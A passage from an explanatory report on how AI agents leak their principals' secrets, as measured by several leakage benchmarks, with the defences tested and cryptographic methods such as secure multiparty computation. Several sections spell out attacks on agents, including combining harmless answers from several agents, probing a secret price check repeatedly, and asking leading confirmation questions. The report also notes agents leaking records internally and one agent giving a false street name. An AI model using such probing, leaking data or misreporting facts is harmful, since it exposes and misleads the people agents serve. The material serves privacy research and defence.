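| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
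| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's result with explicit instructions, but the detailed results put it at 25.0%.)

### What a word-for-word search misses

The June version counted a leak only when the exact private value appeared in the conversation. Suppose an agent says that its team could manage with fewer processors if people worked overtime. The other side now knows where to push, but a search for the exact value finds nothing. A count of this kind is therefore a lower bound, since it misses every hint and paraphrase. (It can occasionally err the other way. In the processor task, 85 is both a private threshold and the public number of processors in one region.)

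For the October version, GPT-5 read each conversation and judged whether a reader could infer each secret. Four-fifths of the leaks by GPT-5's own agents under explicit instructions were partial disclosures, which a word-for-word search would mostly miss. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared detection methods on 1,000 excerpts from agents' records. Searching for planted marker strings found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for things like card numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model that judged meaning raised it to 93%.

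The broader count has the opposite weakness, because a judge can be too quick to see hints. One of the secrets in the October tasks is that an official expects a personal donation if a project goes ahead. The researchers count it as a partial leak if his agent says the project would help his finances and career, which hints at the secret but falls far short of disclosing the donation. GPT-5 was also both a judge and one of the models tested.

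### Messages the user never sees

The agents in these negotiations represent different parties, but companies also split a single job among several of their own agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined what these agents send each other. In one healthcare system, a scheduling agent produced an appointment confirmation that leaked no private data, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

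They then built 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, in which one agent coordinates and another does the work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which experts judged only three necessary for the task. Any other field that turned up counted as a leak. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024.

| Where the researchers looked | Runs with at least one leak |
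|---|---|
| Final answer from a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer from two agents | 27.2% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Anywhere in the two-agent system | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answer but increased leaks across the system as a whole. In 41.7% of all runs, the agents leaked private data internally but not in the final answer. The paper describes this as missing 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem. Only 68.9% of runs leaked at all, so checking only final answers would miss about 60% of the runs that did. The gap between final answers and internal messages was widest for GPT-4o, which leaked in 17.2% of final answers and 76.8% of internal messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both, at 3.3% and 28.1%.

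El Yagoubi and colleagues say most of this is over-sharing inside one organisation rather than a breach. Nobody outside has seen the medical record, but it is now in another agent's messages, and perhaps in logs and shared memory, where an attacker could find it or an agent could carelessly reveal it in a later message.

Wang and Jiang (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Mini, as agents that arrange people's social lives. They used an approach based on contextual integrity, counting a leak when information crosses a boundary set by one of their 352 scenarios. One user, Sarah, is having chemotherapy, and her friends want to go hiking. Her agent leaks nothing if it says she prefers short, shaded trails. Saying she has medical reasons for lighter activity is a partial leak, and mentioning chemotherapy is a full one.

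Agents leaked the most when they worked for the same user, as Sarah's health agent and social agent do. Depending on the model, they leaked 40% to 67% of the private facts to agents on the same user's team, 14% to 29% to another user's agent, and 8% to 10% when competing for something such as a job. The models seem to become more careful when the other side is plainly a rival. That is reassuring when an agent is negotiating a car sale, but less so when a user's own team includes an agent that talks to outsiders.

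### Adding agents to the network

Once a secret reaches one agent, the network's layout affects where it goes next. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) took 485 of the *AgentLeak* scenarios and added agents not permitted to see the secret. It arranged the agents as a star around one coordinator, as a network of equals, or as a hierarchy with a middle layer of manager agents.

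With Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, 61% to 63% of scenarios had at least one unauthorised disclosure, whatever the layout. The share in which the secret reached an added agent varied much more, from 34% to 39% in the star to 43% to 48% among equals and 50% to 52% in the hierarchy. It was zero in the two-agent original, which had no added agents. Networks of four, seven and ten equals gave almost the same result.

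The software that connects the agents also affects how much they leak. In the hierarchy, some secrets could reach an added agent only through a middle manager. They got through in 2.8% of these cases in AutoGen, a framework where each agent has to repeat information for the next, and in 60.3% in LangGraph, which keeps information in a state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram think the shared state explains the difference but haven't ruled out other causes. If they're right, a developer could prevent many leaks by making each agent pass on only what the next one needs instead of giving them all a common record.

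Leakage varied as much between models as between layouts. Secrets reached added agents in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in only 9% to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. But Gemini's leak rate depended on the type of secret. In the hierarchy, it passed on identifiers and account details, such as social security numbers and salaries, less than 4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for internal notes and 63.6% for criminal histories.

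About 60% of first disclosures in messages, final answers and logs came between the first and third turns. Agents revealed a secret 25.9% of the time when asked to confirm a detail, compared with under 3% for other kinds of turn. A seller's agent may therefore be more likely to learn a buyer's limit by asking "so your limit is 9,000, correct?" than by asking what the limit is.

### Harmless answers that add up

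An agent can also give away a secret that it doesn't know. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, describe three agents that each hold one harmless table. One lists which customer numbers bought which products, another lists insurance claims, and the third matches customer numbers to names. An attacker can combine them like this:

1. It asks the first agent who bought both a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The agent replies with a customer number, say 4471.
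2. It asks the insurance agent whether customer 4471 has claimed for a heart condition. The answer is no.
3. It asks the third agent for the customer's name, which is John.

The attacker can now guess that John is worried about his heart and has no diagnosis. The guess may be wrong, because John may have bought the kit for his mother, but an employer could still act on it. Refusing to answer even one of the three questions would have protected him. But a stock planner may need the first answer, and a delivery driver may need the third.

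Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this kind, with harmless requests that also needed several agents' answers. When Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned step by step about each question, they failed to distinguish attacks from harmless requests. Attackers got what they wanted from Qwen 68.9% of the time and from Gemini 65.9% of the time. Honest users succeeded at the same rates. GPT-5 distinguished them better, stopping 70.5% of attacks while still satisfying 63.6% of harmless requests.

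The researchers gave each of these attackers a correct plan of what to ask. Without such a plan, leakage by combination may be much rarer. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for secrets that someone could reconstruct from messages that didn't contain them, and found none in 179,098 cases. Nobody in their scenarios had split a secret into pieces that would fit together or was trying to assemble one. Together, the two results suggest that leakage by combination is mainly a danger when counterparts are trying to piece secrets together.

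### Instructions, refusals and filters

The table shows how the main defences affected leakage and task performance. The tasks and definitions differ between rows, so only the change within each row means much.

| Defence | Tested by | Leakage, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions naming the secrets | Juneja and colleagues, GPT-4 | 61.4% to 56.0% of private facts | 13.5% to 9.2% of groups agree |
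| Detailed privacy rules, two parties | Wang and Jiang | 36% to 32% of private facts | 81.8% to 79.5% |
| Detailed privacy rules, groups | Wang and Jiang | 11% to 13% of private facts | 86.6% to 88.1% |
| Reasoning about what others can infer | Patil and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% to 3.4% of attacks succeed | 65.9% to 52.9% of harmless requests |
| Joint refusal | Patil and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% to 10.1% of attacks succeed | 65.9% to 69.7% of harmless requests |
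| Filtering messages and memory | El Yagoubi and colleagues | 31.5% to 2.4% internally | 78.6% to 73.9% |
| Filtering by recipient | Ogundoyin and Ikram | 96.7% to 29.3% of forbidden disclosures | Not measured; 94.1% of permitted disclosures survive |

Instructing agents to protect private data is the easiest defence to add, but also the weakest. It works best on the output the user sees. In a separate test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a privacy prompt cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks inside the system only from 31% to 29%.

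Wang and Jiang found that instructions can backfire. Their rules gave agents vague phrases to use in place of private facts, such as "has some health considerations" for a diagnosis. This stopped most full disclosures, but agents also began to use the phrases about subjects they would otherwise have left alone, and 10% to 20% of the facts that had stayed hidden became partial leaks. Some of that increase comes from the scoring, because the judge counts the phrases as leaks even though the rules permit them, but the agents' behaviour did change. If Sarah's friends have no reason to wonder about her health, it is safest for her agent not to mention it.

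An agent that reasons about what others can infer keeps track of past questions and estimates what the asker already knows. It refuses to answer if one more answer would complete a sensitive combination. This approach blocked nearly all attacks but also led agents to refuse harmless requests. For GPT-5, most of the benefit came from better information. With a list of the dangerous combinations and a record of past questions, it blocked 92.1% of attacks, and the extra reasoning raised this only to 94.2%. Qwen3-32B blocked just 29.8% with the same list and record, so a weaker model may need explicit guidance on how to reason about inferences. In real use, someone would also have to draw up the list, and John's insurer might not think to include blood-pressure monitors.

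In joint refusal, the agents pool their records of questions and answers and vote on each new question, which a single objection can block. For Gemini and Qwen, this protected somewhat less than reasoning alone but satisfied many more harmless requests. The table doesn't show one drawback. To protect John, the shop and the insurer would have to show each other what strangers have asked them and how they answered. That might be acceptable inside one company, but between companies the shared log would be a new disclosure.

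El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removes any field not on the task's approved list from messages and memory, without relying on the agent's judgement. Across 120 scenarios, it nearly eliminated internal leaks but lowered task success by 4.7 percentage points, mostly where agents needed to share data. Banning agents from sharing any sensitive data reduced task success much more, to between 35% and 65%.

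Approved lists work less well when a fact is permitted for one agent and forbidden for another. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter therefore checks who is about to receive each fact, where it can tell, and encrypts, rewrites or removes the fact if that agent isn't permitted to have it. Blanket removal stopped about as many forbidden disclosures but kept only 20.5% of the permitted ones. The 94.1% in the table deserves some caution because it rests on 303 permitted disclosures from ten scenarios, and the paper reports that none of them got through without a filter, when one would expect nearly all of them to.

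A filter can only block a secret it detects, unlike cryptographic methods that compute a result without revealing the inputs. Of the leaks that got past Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, 95.5% were facts it had failed to detect. It let through 17.6% of forbidden facts such as names and addresses, but 55.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context, such as a legal strategy.

### Does keeping secrets make agents fail?

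The June version of *MAGPIE* seems to show that agents cooperate less successfully when they leak less. When agents leaked no more than 10% of their secrets, they reached agreement 10.8% of the time and succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with averages of 51% and 29.7%. But the low leakage may be a result of the failure, because a conversation that stays vague or stalls for any reason will produce few leaks and no agreement.

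In the October version, task scores again tended to rise with leakage, but GPT-5 generally scored highest and leaked the least. The tasks were so hard that Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached full agreement. GPT-4's drop from 13.5% to 9.2% is a difference of about nine tasks in 200.

A better test gives agents the same tasks with and without secrets to keep. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks in which two agents with different owners produce something together, such as a schedule or a database. When GPT-5.1 opened the conversation, the pair completed 81.8% of tasks if they could share freely and 71.3% if they had secrets to keep. In the runs with secrets, they kept them 74.0% of the time, and both kept them and completed the task 54.3% of the time. About 76% of the runs that completed the task therefore kept the secrets, slightly more than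 the 74.0% among all runs with secrets. Having secrets to keep made the tasks harder for GPT-5.1, but leaking the secrets doesn't seem to have helped it complete them.

Qwen3-32B looks worse on the same calculation, keeping the secrets in only 40% of its successful runs. But the paper's figures for this model can't all be right. With one partner, it completed the task in 64% of runs and kept the secrets in 71%, so it must have done both in at least 35%, but the paper reports 30%. It also completed more tasks with secrets than without, 46.3% against 39.3%, which suggests that differences of a few points between these tests may not mean much.

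Some agents revealed secrets at the start, and about three-quarters of the worst violations came in an agent's first three messages. Others hid too much. One agent, told to hide the port number in a web address, also removed other parts of the address. Another, which had to keep the location of utilities vague, gave a different street. A partner can ask about missing information, but it has no reason to question a plausible street name.

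### How far the numbers carry

All the main experiments use invented scenarios, and language models wrote many of them. The choice of scenarios can greatly change the result. With no attacker and no defence, agents in the main *AgentLeak* experiment leaked private data through their internal messages in 69% of runs. The rate was 31% in the smaller set of scenarios that *AgentLeak* used to compare defences.

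Many of the models are also old. Erdogan and colleagues tested bargaining with Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but the newest model in these leakage experiments is Gemini-3.7-Flash, which did much better than the other three models in its test. GPT-5 leaked less than half as much as GPT-4 when told what to keep secret, but GPT-5-mini did worst in the network test, behind two older models. A principal can't assume a newer model will leak less, especially when the secrets don't look like account numbers.

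The hardest problem is deciding how much leakage is right. In the *AgentLeak* scenarios, experts listed the fields that each task needed, so a perfect agent would score zero. The *MAGPIE* negotiations have no such list. If an agent has to explain why it can't accept fewer than 90 processors, some of its 25% leakage may be disclosure that its principal would gladly accept to get the deal. A fairer measure would compare what the agent revealed with the least it could have revealed to get the same deal.

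The percentages also don't measure how much harm a leak does. A hint about a deadline counts the same as a hint about a bribe, and the researchers mostly didn't check whether a counterpart exploited what it heard. In the used-car experiments, the better-informed agents generally didn't exploit what they heard.

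## Can agents agree on a plan without showing each other their data?

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties work out a joint result, such as a price or a timetable, without showing each other the data they put in. If agents keep their secrets out of the conversation this way, they don't need a filter to catch them.

Cryptographers define security for MPC by imagining a trustworthy go-between. Each party privately gives the go-between its data, and the go-between computes the result, announces it and reveals nothing else. An MPC protocol is secure if nobody learns more by taking part than they would have learned from that announcement. MPC therefore can't hide anything that the parties could work out from the result itself.

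### Adding three loads in secret

Suppose the delivery firms Red, Blue and Green each have up to five pallets to send to the same town, and want to know whether one lorry could take them all. Red has 3, Blue has 5 and Green has 4, but none of them wants to tell the others how much business it has. They can find the total by additive secret sharing, which works like this:

1. The firms agree to count modulo 17, which means that after 16 they start again at 0. Their total can't exceed 15, so it will never wrap round.
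2. Each firm splits its load into three shares. Red picks 11 and 2 at random, then chooses 7 as the last share, because 11 + 2 + 7 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17.
3. Each firm keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
4. Each firm adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the sum. The total of these sums, modulo 17, is the total load.

| | Share held by Red | Share held by Blue | Share held by Green |
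|---|---|---|---|
| **Red's load, 3** | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| **Blue's load, 5** | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| **Green's load, 4** | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| **Sum, modulo 17** | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The sums add up to 29, which is 12 modulo 17. Red has seen one of Blue's shares, the 6, but Blue chose that number at random, so it would have been just as likely if Blue's load had been 0.

Adding secret numbers is easy because each firm does it alone with the shares it holds. Multiplying two of them, or finding out which is larger, takes several rounds of messages. The firms might prefer a protocol that reveals only whether the total is below the lorry's capacity, but it would be slower.

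### Who might cheat, and how

This protocol works only if everyone follows it. If Green announced 1 instead of 16, the total would come out as 14 and nobody would notice. Cryptographers call parties semi-honest if they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see, and malicious if they may also break the rules. Some protocols catch malicious parties by running the calculation twice, once on the real inputs and once on the same inputs multiplied by a random number that nobody knows. If the two runs don't match, the parties stop before revealing anything.

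A protocol's designers also have to make an assumption about how many parties might collude. Protocols that need an honest majority are much faster than those that stay secure no matter how many of the other parties collude. In 2026, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues measured the difference in *The Final Security Frontier*, using a calculation in which three satellites combine their measurements of an object they are inspecting while each hides how accurate its own sensors are. The table gives the fastest time under each assumption.

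| | Semi-honest parties | Malicious parties |
|---|---|---|
| **At most one of the three is dishonest** | 0.28 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| **Two of the three may be dishonest** | About 42 seconds | About 47 minutes |

(The paper's text gives 69.5 seconds where the table has 42, but its detailed timings add up to 42.) Preparation that doesn't depend on the data takes up almost all of the two longer times. Satellites could do this preparation before a planned inspection, and the rest would take about a second.

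Assuming an honest majority can be risky among AI agents, because one dishonest party might control most of the agents in a protocol. The agents would need to know something about who controls each of them before they could rely on the faster protocols, which depend on that assumption.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

On 14 January 2008, Danish farmers used MPC to trade the right to grow sugar beet. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes this as the first large-scale practical use of MPC. The European Union had cut its support for the crop, and the farmers needed a national market to move production to where it was still profitable. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the auction had to find the price at which total supply met total demand.

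Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beet, was a poor choice to run the sugar beet auction because it could have used the bids to judge which farmers were struggling when it next negotiated their contracts. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* explains that the growers' association couldn't run the auction alone either, because some of the contracts secured farmers' debts to Danisco. A consultancy would have been expensive. So Danisco, the association and the research team each ran one of three computers, and each farmer's computer split his bids into encrypted shares for those three.

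The three computers used their shares of the bids to add up supply and demand at the middle price, then compared the totals. If demand was higher, they moved to a higher price, and otherwise to a lower one. Each comparison halved the range, so they needed only about 12 to search 4,000 prices. They could make the result of each comparison public, because anyone who knows the final price can work it out. They also revealed how much each farmer had offered to trade at the final price, but not at any other price.

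The 1,229 bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. The researchers didn't time the real auction because they thought it wrong to compute anything the farmers hadn't been told about. In test runs on three laptops with random bids, 500 farmers took under 15 minutes and 3,000 took under 90 minutes. With that many farmers, the computers spent most of the time decrypting shares of millions of numbers, and comparisons were no longer the bottleneck.

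The researchers had considered a method that needed less computation, in which one computer would shuffle the bids and another would decrypt them without knowing whose they were. But Danisco would then have seen how much the farmers together would grow at every price, which is valuable to a monopolist even without their names.

Any two of the three computers could have reconstructed all the bids by pooling their shares. This was a reasonable risk because Danisco and the growers had opposed interests, and pooling shares would have given away each side's own secrets or its chance of a fair price. The protocol also assumed semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but may try to learn from the data they receive. Bogetoft and colleagues say that none of the three parties suspected the others of sabotage. They also say that none wanted responsibility for storing the bids, and they describe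 the arrangement as a way to "choose not to know".

### Satellites that keep their secrets

Satellite operators who won't publish their orbits could use MPC to find out whether two satellites are likely to collide. In 2010 DARPA, the American military's research agency, set teams of cryptographers to work on this, according to Scientific American. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) showed that the calculation was feasible. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) ran it for two operators in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

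A few minutes is fast enough for one pair of satellites that will meet in two days. But at three minutes a pair, a single laptop would take about 40 years to check every Starlink satellite against every other manoeuvring satellite that the fleet encountered in 2026. The operators would first have to pick out the risky pairs, perhaps from public radar tracking or a coarse index like the one that delivery drones use.

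Brandon and colleagues look at satellites less than 500 kilometres apart, which may have to avoid each other without help from the ground. At that range, each can see where the other is, so hiding positions would waste time. Their protocol instead hides each satellite's data about its own uncertainty, which can reveal how good its sensors are and help others predict where it will go. On small computers of a type likely to survive in orbit, a collision-avoidance calculation took 7.38 seconds with semi-honest parties. Protecting it against a malicious partner took 965 seconds, or about 16 minutes, but the satellites need an answer within five minutes.

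That result limits who can use the method. Two friendly space agencies could accept the faster version, but the operators of rival reconnaissance satellites, who have the strongest reasons to hide their data, are also the least likely to trust each other to follow the protocol.

### Timetables and shared plans

In many planning problems, each agent chooses one option, such as a time slot at a loading bay, and each pair of agents has a table showing the cost of every combination of their choices. The agents want the plan with the lowest total cost. Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimisation problem, and they distinguish four things that agents may want to hide: who is taking part, who affects whom, the costs, and the choices.

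Goldklang, Grinshpoun and Tassa (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Solution of DCOPs by Local Search*, hide the last three of these. Their method adds secret sharing to a simple procedure in which agents keep switching to better options:

1. Each agent picks a slot at random.
2. It works out what its choice would cost each other agent in every slot that agent might pick, and sends shares of these costs to everybody. It includes costs of zero for agents it never affects, so that nobody can tell which agents those are.
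3. The agents add up their shares. Between them they now hold the total cost of every slot for every agent, but none of them can read it.
4. A random selection of agents may switch. For each one, the group finds the cheapest slot by comparing the costs in secret, and only that agent learns the answer.
5. The agents go back to the second step, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The paper reports that this method solved problems with 100 agents in three minutes, while earlier private methods had managed at most 24. "Solved" overstates the result, because the method hadn't finished a single round after two minutes and so had time for only one. A random plan for 100 agents would have scored about 9,900 on average in these tests, where lower is better, and the method got this down to 9,087, an 8% reduction. With 30 agents, it had time for more rounds and achieved a 43% reduction. It was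 still far better than the older private method in the comparison, which produced nothing in three minutes for 60 agents or more.

Secrecy slows other methods too. *P-SyncBB*, which always finds the best plan, takes about ten times as long as the ordinary version of the same algorithm. Many earlier methods also relied on agents not pooling what they had seen. *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (2019) presents the first method that could withstand such pooling, and Goldklang and colleagues' method withstands it as long as most agents don't take part.

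The time a calculation takes can reveal private information, even if the calculation itself is perfectly secret. An ordinary planner stops as soon as it finds a good plan, so if it stops quickly, the agents learn that nobody's private constraints were hard to satisfy. They could hide this by always taking as long as the hardest case would need, which wastes time, or by always stopping after a fixed number of rounds, which sometimes leaves them without a plan. In 2017, Jan Tožička, Michal Štolba and Antonín Komenda proved that no method in a broad class of planning methods can at once be fully private, efficient, and certain to find a plan whenever one exists.

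Carrying out the plan also reveals parts of it. In one of the methods that *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) tests, the agents arrange meetings without learning who else has been invited to each, but the participants find out when they attend.

### Fully private negotiation

Agents can also negotiate several issues at once without showing each other their data. In *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025), up to 17 agents chose which items to include in a joint agreement, subject to a limit on the total cost. Each agent had a private value for every item. The search started from a random agreement, added or removed one item at a time, and kept the changes that raised the total value. It sometimes also kept a change that lowered the total value, to avoid getting stuck.

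An older protocol hid the agents' values but showed everyone each agreement tried during the search, so an observer could learn which items the group cared about. Sakuma and colleagues hid those intermediate agreements as well, so that the agents saw only the final one. With 17 agents, the running time rose from 677 seconds to 10,659, or nearly three hours, and the data sent rose from 71 gigabytes to 2.3 terabytes.

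Generating random numbers took a third of the measured time with 2 agents and 70% with 16. The search uses these numbers to choose which item to change and whether to accept a worse agreement. No party is allowed to know them, so the computers have to generate them jointly.

The researchers estimate that the time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple the time. Their own breakdown suggests faster growth, as the measured steps took 500 seconds with 8 agents and about 7,500 seconds with 16, which is 15 times as long. They also ran everything on one laptop, so the data never crossed a network. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a single gigabit connection would take about five hours.

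Nobody would wait that long to arrange a lunch. A dozen companies negotiating a supply contract might, since their lawyers take longer.

### What MPC can't check or compute

MPC computes the agreed result from the parties' inputs, whether or not those inputs are true. In the car sale, the buyer and the seller have the same reasons to misreport their limits to an MPC protocol as to a marketplace, so MPC can't prevent the loss of sales that misreporting causes.

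Keeping data private can remove one motive for lying, though. Bogetoft and colleagues point out that farmers might have bid differently to protect themselves if they had feared Danisco would see their bids. And with more than a thousand bidders, few farmers could have moved the price much by lying.

MPC also needs an exact statement of what to compute. The Danish auction needed only addition and comparison, plus rules agreed beforehand for when supply and demand didn't quite match. Agents built on language models bargain in more open-ended ways. A seller's agent might offer to include winter tyres if the buyer collects the car by Friday, and no one will have written a formula for what that offer is worth.

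In principle, the agents could run the language model itself inside the protocol, because a model is a long series of calculations such as additions and multiplications. In 2023, a system called PUMA ran a model with 7 billion parameters this way, taking about five minutes to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. At that speed, a 200-token reply would take about 17 hours.

A more practical compromise is to use MPC only for the few steps that have a formula. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), a buyer's agent and a seller's agent first check whether any price would suit both, without revealing their price limits. The check takes 120 milliseconds and prevents negotiations that could not succeed. The agents then exchange offers until these are close together, and settle on the midpoint. A counterpart may still be able to guess a limit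 from the pattern of offers, and an agent that chats as it bargains can also reveal its limit in conversation.

### When the answer reveals the question

If MPC instead of a marketplace set the midpoint price of the car, the buyer could still work out the seller's limit from that price and his own limit.

With more parties, the total reveals less about each one's load, but it can still reveal a lot. Red knows that the total load is 12 and that its own is 3, so Blue and Green have 9 pallets between them. Since neither can have more than 5, one has 4 and the other 5. Red would have learned less from a total near the middle of the range. If every load from 0 to 5 is equally likely, Blue's load contains about 2.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and Red learns about 0.7 of a bit from the total on average. But if Red and Green share their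 loads with each other, they can subtract both from the total and get Blue's exactly.

A yes-or-no answer reveals less only if the question isn't repeated. Suppose the buyer's limit is 9,000, and the seller knows only that it lies between 5,000 and 10,000. The seller's agent runs the secret check for whether a deal is possible several times, each time with a different false minimum.

| Seller's false minimum | Is a deal possible? | What the seller now knows about the buyer's limit |
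|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | Yes | 7,500 to 10,000 |
| 8,750 | Yes | 8,750 to 10,000 |
| 9,375 | No | 8,750 to 9,375 |
| 9,062 | No | 8,750 to 9,062 |
| 8,906 | Yes | 8,906 to 9,062 |

As with trial offers to a copied agent, the seller needs only 13 checks to find the buyer's limit to the dollar, and at 120 milliseconds each they would take less than two seconds. The buyer's agent can refuse to repeat the check with the same counterpart, but that helps only if the seller can't come back under another name.

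Brandon and colleagues found a subtler leak of this kind in their own satellite calculation. The calculation produces a steering command, which only the satellite being steered receives. But that satellite knows almost everything else that went into the command, so it could work backwards to the other satellite's secret data. The researchers therefore scramble the less important digits of the command. The satellite still steers about as well as before, because thrusters are only accurate to within a few per cent. The researchers leave open what happens when the same satellites repeat the calculation many times, which might let one of them average out the scrambling.

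### Hiding one party in a crowd

Differential privacy turns the idea of adding noise into a guarantee. It limits how much any one party's data can affect the probability of each possible result. Suppose M is a procedure with some randomness in it, and x and x′ are two sets of inputs that differ only in one party's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

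Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The smaller the number ε, the stronger the protection. Suppose Red thinks Blue is equally likely to have 1 pallet or 5, and knows everyone else's load. If ε is 1, no result can make Red more than 73% sure which it is, and if ε is 0.1, the limit is about 52%.

The usual way to achieve this for a total is to add random noise whose average size is the most that one party could change the total, divided by ε. One firm can change the total load by up to 5 pallets, so with ε at 1 the published total is off by 5 pallets on average. That error makes the total useless for three firms with 12 pallets between them, but it is only about 0.1% for 1,000 firms with 4,000 pallets. Strengthening the protection to ε = 0.1 raises the larger group's error to a little over 1%.

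Differential privacy therefore suits large groups and does little for two bargainers. One side's limit can shift the midpoint price of the car by up to 2,500 dollars. With ε at 1, the added noise would change the price by 2,500 dollars on average, which could easily put it outside the range that both sides accept. Raising ε to 5 cuts the average error to 500 dollars, but the odds a counterpart assigns to a guess about that limit could then shift by a factor of 148, which leaves the limit poorly protected. Brandon and colleagues rejected the standard form of differential privacy for a similar reason, since their satellite had only one secret input and no others to mask it.

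The protection also weakens with each result released. Ten results at ε = 1 can together reveal as much as one at ε = 10, so someone has to track what each party has already taken part in.

Noise can replace cryptography as well as supplement it. *Differentially Private Multi-Agent Constraint Optimization* uses noise for the timetable problems above, arguing that the cryptographic methods were too slow even for moderately sized problems. However, the noise changes the answer, whereas Goldklang and colleagues' agents reach exactly the plan they would have reached without any secrecy.

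### A result of one's own

Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for most plans. If 1,000 vans need routes through a city, Red's route has to depend on where Red's van is going. A procedure that hid Red's destination by making the route nearly the same for every destination would send the van to the wrong place.

In 2014 the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues used a weaker condition, joint differential privacy, to deal with this. Each party's own result may depend on its data as much as it likes, but the results that everyone else receives, taken together, may not. In symbols, if M₋ᵢ(x) stands for the results that go to everyone except party i, then

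Pr[M₋ᵢ(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋ᵢ(x′) ∈ S]

whenever x and x′ differ only in party i's data. All the other firms could pool their routes and still learn little about where Red's van was going.

Agents can coordinate their routes without sending them to other firms if a traffic service publishes a noisy forecast of how many vans will be on each street. Each agent then combines the forecast with its own destination and picks the fastest route. The forecast hardly depends on any one van, but the service would still see everyone's plans unless it added them up with secure multi-party computation (MPC).

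This doesn't help with the car, because the buyer and seller both learn the price, and a price that varies freely with the buyer's limit reveals something about that limit to the seller. It also doesn't stop a rival from watching Red's van from the kerb.

### Asking fewer questions

The other way to reveal less is to choose rules that need less information. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) studies an organiser who learns about the parties by asking yes-or-no questions, one party at a time. It calls a procedure contextually private if the organiser learns only what it needs to determine the outcome.

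Suppose three buyers want the same car and would bid 9,000, 8,400 and 7,000. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The auctioneer can run this auction by starting at 10,000 and lowering the price until somebody accepts. The winner reveals its bid of 9,000, which is the price anyway, and the losers reveal only that they would have bid less. A serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns choosing from whatever is left, is also contextually private.

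A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, reveals more than the auctioneer needs to determine the winner and the price. If three buyers are willing to pay 9,000, 8,400 and 7,000, an auctioneer that starts high and lowers the price learns that the winner would have paid 9,000, although a bid of 8,900 would also have won at a price of 8,400. An auctioneer that starts low and raises the price learns when the buyer at 7,000 drops out, which doesn't affect the result either. Haupt and Hitzig prove that no order of questions avoids this problem. They prove the same for every rule that produces a stable matching, in which no two parties would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

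An organiser that questions bidders one at a time has to choose between a rule that rewards honesty and one that needs less disclosure. Bidders do best to be honest in a second-price auction. A first-price auction needs less disclosure, but it gives them a reason to bid less than the car is worth to them.

The auctioneer can avoid this choice by asking about the whole group, for example whether at least two buyers would pay 8,400. If they would, but fewer than two would pay 8,401, the price is 8,400, and the auctioneer only has to ask who would pay more. Haupt and Hitzig show that questions about numbers of bidders make both the second-price auction and a market of many buyers and sellers contextually private. MPC can compute the answers without showing anyone the individual replies. The Danish computers did much the same when they compared total demand with total supply at 12 prices out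 of 4,000.

Two bargainers can reveal very little if they accept a price that neither influences. Suppose a marketplace fixes the price of the car at 7,500 before either agent reports anything, and each agent answers only yes or no. Neither has any reason to lie, and the seller learns from a sale only that the buyer would have paid at least 7,500. If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 5,000 and 10,000, this achieves 75% of the possible gain on average. The best procedure possible under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem achieves 84%, but an equilibrium that does so requires both sides to name prices from which their limits can be worked out. The fixed price is much more private and achieves nine percentage points less of the gain. But the buyer with a limit of 9,000 and the seller with a limit of 8,000 don't trade, because the seller has to refuse 7,500.

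## Can secure hardware let agents share secrets and then forget them?

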